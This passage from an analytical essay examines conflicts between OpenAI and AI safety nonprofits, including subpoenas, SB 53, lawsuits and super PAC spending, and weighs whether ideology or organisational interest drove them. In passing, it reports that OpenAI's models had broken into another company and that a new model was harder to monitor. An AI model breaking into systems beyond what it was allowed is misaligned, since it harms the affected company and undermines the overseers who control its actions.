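| Altman's attempt to remove Toner, 2023 | Control of OpenAI's board | Toner lost her seat; Altman briefly lost his job | Neither willingly | Toner later praised some of OpenAI's safety work | Altman |
| Non-disparagement terms, 2024 | Former staff's freedom to criticise | Threat to equity they had earned | OpenAI, within a week | OpenAI's Joshua Achiam later called Daniel Kokotajlo "heroic" | OpenAI |
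| Musk's lawsuit, 2024–26 | Control of OpenAI | Two years of litigation | Neither; Musk lost and said he would appeal | Musk and Altman praised the same essay in 2026 | Musk |
| Campaign against the restructuring, 2025 | Control of OpenAI | 20 conditions on the company | OpenAI, in part | OpenAI gave a grant to a coalition member | Nonprofits |
| SB 53, 2025 | State law | New duties for large developers | OpenAI, a year later | OpenAI tested models with government institutes | Nonprofits for the bill; OpenAI's policy team for an exemption |
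| Subpoenas to seven nonprofits, 2025 | Critics' funders and private papers | Legal work, lost time, trouble getting insurance | OpenAI stopped pursuing documents but did not apologise | OpenAI staff signed a 2026 letter that Encode helped organise | OpenAI and its outside lawyers |
| Complaints about CANI, 2025 | Lobbying disclosure | A complaint to a state regulator | Neither | None known | OpenAI |
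| Complaint to NBC, 2025 | A disclosure in an article | Small | NBC | None known | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, 2026 | Whether SB 53 binds OpenAI to its own framework | Bad publicity | Neither | None known | The Midas Project |
| Spending against Alex Bores, 2025–26 | State and federal law | More than $8.1 million in attacks | Greg Brockman stopped giving | OpenAI staff pledged money to a rival super PAC | Investors and Brockman |
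| AI-written news site and anonymous accounts, 2026 | Campaigners' reputations | Pressure on one critic's clients | Leading the Future dropped a vendor | None known | A vendor and people connected with the super PAC |
| Donor maps, 2023–26 | Campaigners' reputations | Suspicion about their motives | Neither | None known | Journalists, researchers and political groups |
| Attack on effective altruism, 2026 | Federal policy on slowing AI | Ridicule; effect on legislation unknown | Neither | Companies and nonprofits asked for similar rules | The Trump administration |
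| The MisAnthropic Statement, 2026 | Anthropic's reputation before its share sale | Not yet known | Neither, so far | METR had just reviewed Anthropic's risk report | Nonprofits, academics and accelerationists |

### What the fights were about

Seven of these fourteen episodes were directly about who would control a company or what the law would require, so politer language would not have settled them. OpenAI's nonprofit would either keep its claim on profits above the cap or lose it, and California would either exempt companies with federal agreements from its rules or not. Only the dispute with NBC was purely about wording.

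The restructuring was also where OpenAI most misjudged its critics. In another post that thezvi collects, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote that scepticism about OpenAI's for-profit plans was the majority position in the AI safety community. Kwon therefore had no need to invoke Musk to explain why a safety group would oppose the plans. Hadfield-Menell thought OpenAI was making Musk a scapegoat for the real concerns of a broad coalition.

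The burden on the target is weaker evidence of how opposed the two sides were, because it depends so much on the target's size. A subpoena that Meta's lawyers could handle easily was a heavy burden for Encode. OpenAI may have given little thought to how its demands would affect such a small group. That would be careless, but it would not show that OpenAI's leaders rejected what the group believed.

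### When OpenAI gave way

OpenAI changed course several times, usually when someone with power over it objected. It dropped the non-disparagement terms after its staff and the press criticized them. It kept the nonprofit in formal control after two attorneys general intervened. It asked for a tougher SB 53 only after its models had broken into another company. The nonprofits had argued for some of these changes first, but there is no clear case in which OpenAI made a major concession to them alone.

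This pattern fits self-defence better than a quarrel between allies. An apology for the subpoenas would have been an easy way to make peace with people OpenAI considered allies. Thezvi, one of its harshest critics, wrote that a prompt apology from Altman, with a promise to prevent a repeat, would have left him about 50% less concerned about the incident. OpenAI may have had a legal reason not to apologise, since admitting that its demands were excessive could have helped Musk in court. Even so, it put its position in the lawsuit ahead of its relations with the safety groups.

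The nonprofits compromised too. The Not For Private Gain campaigners thanked the attorneys general for a settlement that fell well short of their demands. But they had no leverage once the officials had decided, so their thanks do not show that they had come to trust OpenAI.

### Cooperation during the conflicts

The best evidence of continuing ties comes from individual employees. In July 2026, staff at all the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Encode had helped organise less than a year after OpenAI subpoenaed the nonprofit. Joshua Achiam publicly criticised the subpoenas while leading mission alignment at OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about them.

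Helen Toner and Nathan Calvin praised OpenAI's safety research in the same posts where they attacked its policy work. They would have had little reason to make this distinction if they thought OpenAI was wholly their enemy.

Joint testing is limited evidence of friendship between OpenAI and safety nonprofits, because OpenAI's testing partners, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, are government bodies, not nonprofits like Encode. No joint research between OpenAI and any of the seven subpoenaed groups is publicly known. Most of the seven campaign or do legal work and don't test models, so there may have been no joint research to break off.

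The two sides also share a way of thinking about risk. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which adopts Gebru and Torres's argument, traces the safety frameworks that AI companies publish to the AI safety movement's concern with catastrophe. SB 53 made such frameworks mandatory. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, both sides accepted that a company should define dangerous capabilities in advance and prepare for them. They disagreed about whether OpenAI had to keep its promise as written.

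Gebru and Torres and their critics can all fairly point to that as common ground, but they may still be genuine opponents, just as two parties to a contract can agree on its definitions and still go to court over whether one of them has to pay.

### Who was hostile to whom

OpenAI's executives mostly attacked their critics' funding and possible links to Musk. They said much less against the idea that AI could be catastrophic, which Altman has often expressed. Chris Lehane came closest to disputing it when he blamed doomers' rhetoric for the attack on Altman's home.

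Investors have condemned the belief itself. On the day of that attack, Andreessen called doomers an "apocalypse cult" and posted a picture of Charles Manson, according to Religion News Service. In response to an all-expenses-paid residency for people who make videos about AI's dangers, Andreessen described the core of the movement as "a Berkeley lifestyle grift" and Verdon called the project "evil", according to Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*.

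These remarks show real ideological hostility, though regulation could also reduce the value of Andreessen's investments. Ethan Zuckerman, who uses the term TESCREAL critically in Prospect, thinks both doomers and accelerationists are sincere. An investor can sincerely believe that regulation would cost lives and also profit from its defeat.

The administration brought a government's interests into the dispute, and critics told Forlini that the administration's attack on effective altruism was a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The lawyers' role is the hardest to assess. Outside counsel may have chosen the subpoenas' wording, but Kwon defended it.

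### Cases that resist classification

OpenAI's subpoenas partly fit the self-defence explanation. Two of the recipients, the San Francisco Foundation and Ekō, are general civic groups that shared the others' opposition to the restructuring but not a belief about extinction, so Torres's idea of a family dispute does not cover them. However, self-defence against Musk cannot explain why OpenAI wanted Encode's documents on SB 53. The company may also have been defending itself against regulation, which would make the subpoenas a political act carried out through a lawsuit. No public evidence shows who decided to include the SB 53 request, so OpenAI's motive remains uncertain.

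The campaign against Bores seems to have been only partly a contest between accelerationists and safety advocates. Investors who oppose most AI rules funded it, and Bores had written an AI bill. But Anthropic and one of its investors paid for part of the other side, and the winner had co-sponsored Bores's bill. Voters were choosing between two supporters of AI regulation while rival companies' backers fought over which of them to punish. Ideology explains why the donors cared about the law, but commercial rivalry probably explains some of the amounts they spent.

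Sacks's theory had reasonable support until the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and given $20 million to a network that backs safety rules, and the nonprofits had directed most of their campaigns at OpenAI. That focus had an innocent reason, since OpenAI was converting a charity and Anthropic had never been one. The theory became much weaker in October and November, when METR criticised Anthropic's risk report and many safety advocates signed the statement against it.

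The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the Center was among the signers, just before Anthropic was due to go public. The Center had depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic. The timing of the attack suggests that this funding had not bought the Center's loyalty to the company.

The Center does not seem to have been acting for OpenAI either. In September, its newsletter covered the chief executives' calls for a slowdown alongside concerns that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

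The statement does not show that its signers share a programme. It complains that Anthropic has weakened its safety promises, which would trouble Tegmark and Soares, and that it has lobbied for "self-serving regulation", which accelerationists have been saying for years. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also lists as a signer Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a champion of the open models that accelerationists tend to favour. Another signer, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs his own AI company. Some signers want stricter rules for Anthropic and others want fewer rules for its rivals, but each could object to the company's reputation for safety.

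### Why bitterness and ancestry prove little

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Everyone expects enemies to fight bitterly, and Torres expects relatives to do so too, so a bitter fight is no reason to prefer either explanation.

People with similar beliefs can loathe each other. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI together, and both have said that AI could destroy humanity, but they then spent more than two years in court. Brennan told Religion News Service that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran", and thought many rationalists disliked Andreessen because their views were so close to his. This is a surprising concession from Brennan, a critic of the TESCREAL thesis, and it supports Torres's view of the psychology of the conflict.

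The accusations also do not show which camp an accuser belongs to, because a fellow futurist and a political adviser made similar ones. Ben Goertzel is a leading exponent of cosmism, so Torres would place him firmly inside the TESCREAL bundle. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) described Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by an organised ideological group. Days earlier, the political adviser Sacks and his co-hosts had called the wider alarm a "psyop".

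Shared origins are just as unreliable as proof that a conflict is superficial, because two groups with the same origins can come to want opposite things, as even one person can over time. The best example is Yudkowsky, whose institute originally aimed to speed up progress towards AI, as Torres points out. Salon reports that his early conferences helped the founders of DeepMind find an investor. He now wants an international ban on the work such companies do. He kept many of his old beliefs about what superintelligence could achieve, but changed his mind about whether anyone could control it.

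Torres would answer that the ban is meant to be temporary and that its supporters' long-term goal has not changed. There is good evidence for this. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, joked in a post quoted by Truthdig that an accelerationist about everything except a few technologies like AI weapons is called a "doomer". But AI is the exception, and every dispute in the table is about AI. Torres would see two people who agree about settling other galaxies as close in outlook, but they would still be opponents in a legislature if they disagreed about whether a government may stop a training run next year.

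The map is also a poor guide to alliances. It puts safety advocates next to accelerationists and far from people who work on present harms, but in August 2025 safety nonprofits joined a coalition of civil rights, labour and philanthropic groups to question OpenAI's restructuring. Torres was comparing visions of the future, not trying to predict coalitions, so this limits what the thesis can explain about these conflicts without refuting it.

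Torres's prediction about peace has had one partial test. By September 2026, Altman was describing the danger in terms that many safety advocates could accept, but the conflict continued. A few months may be too short a test, and Torres made the prediction about accelerationists, who still think the risk is close to zero. But for OpenAI and the nonprofits, agreeing that AI was dangerous did not settle who should be trusted to control it.

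### Organisations and worldviews

Organisations have interests that their members' beliefs do not determine, and much of the confusion comes from treating their disputes as disputes between worldviews. OpenAI needed a structure that investors would accept, and Encode needed the attorneys general to reject the structure OpenAI proposed. They would have been opponents even if all their employees had given the same estimate of extinction risk.

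Conversely, people with very different beliefs can work in the same organisation or move in the same circles. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, and then stayed at the company. Brennan has friends at Anthropic and friends who think the company is part of the problem, and describes parties at which half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct". Such friendships are real, but they do not decide what a company's lawyers demand or what its executives tell a governor.

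Opposing worldviews do not always produce conflict between organisations. Altman has warned that AI might destroy the world, which is the central claim of the AI safety movement. Andreessen has said it will not, yet his firm remains one of OpenAI's shareholders.
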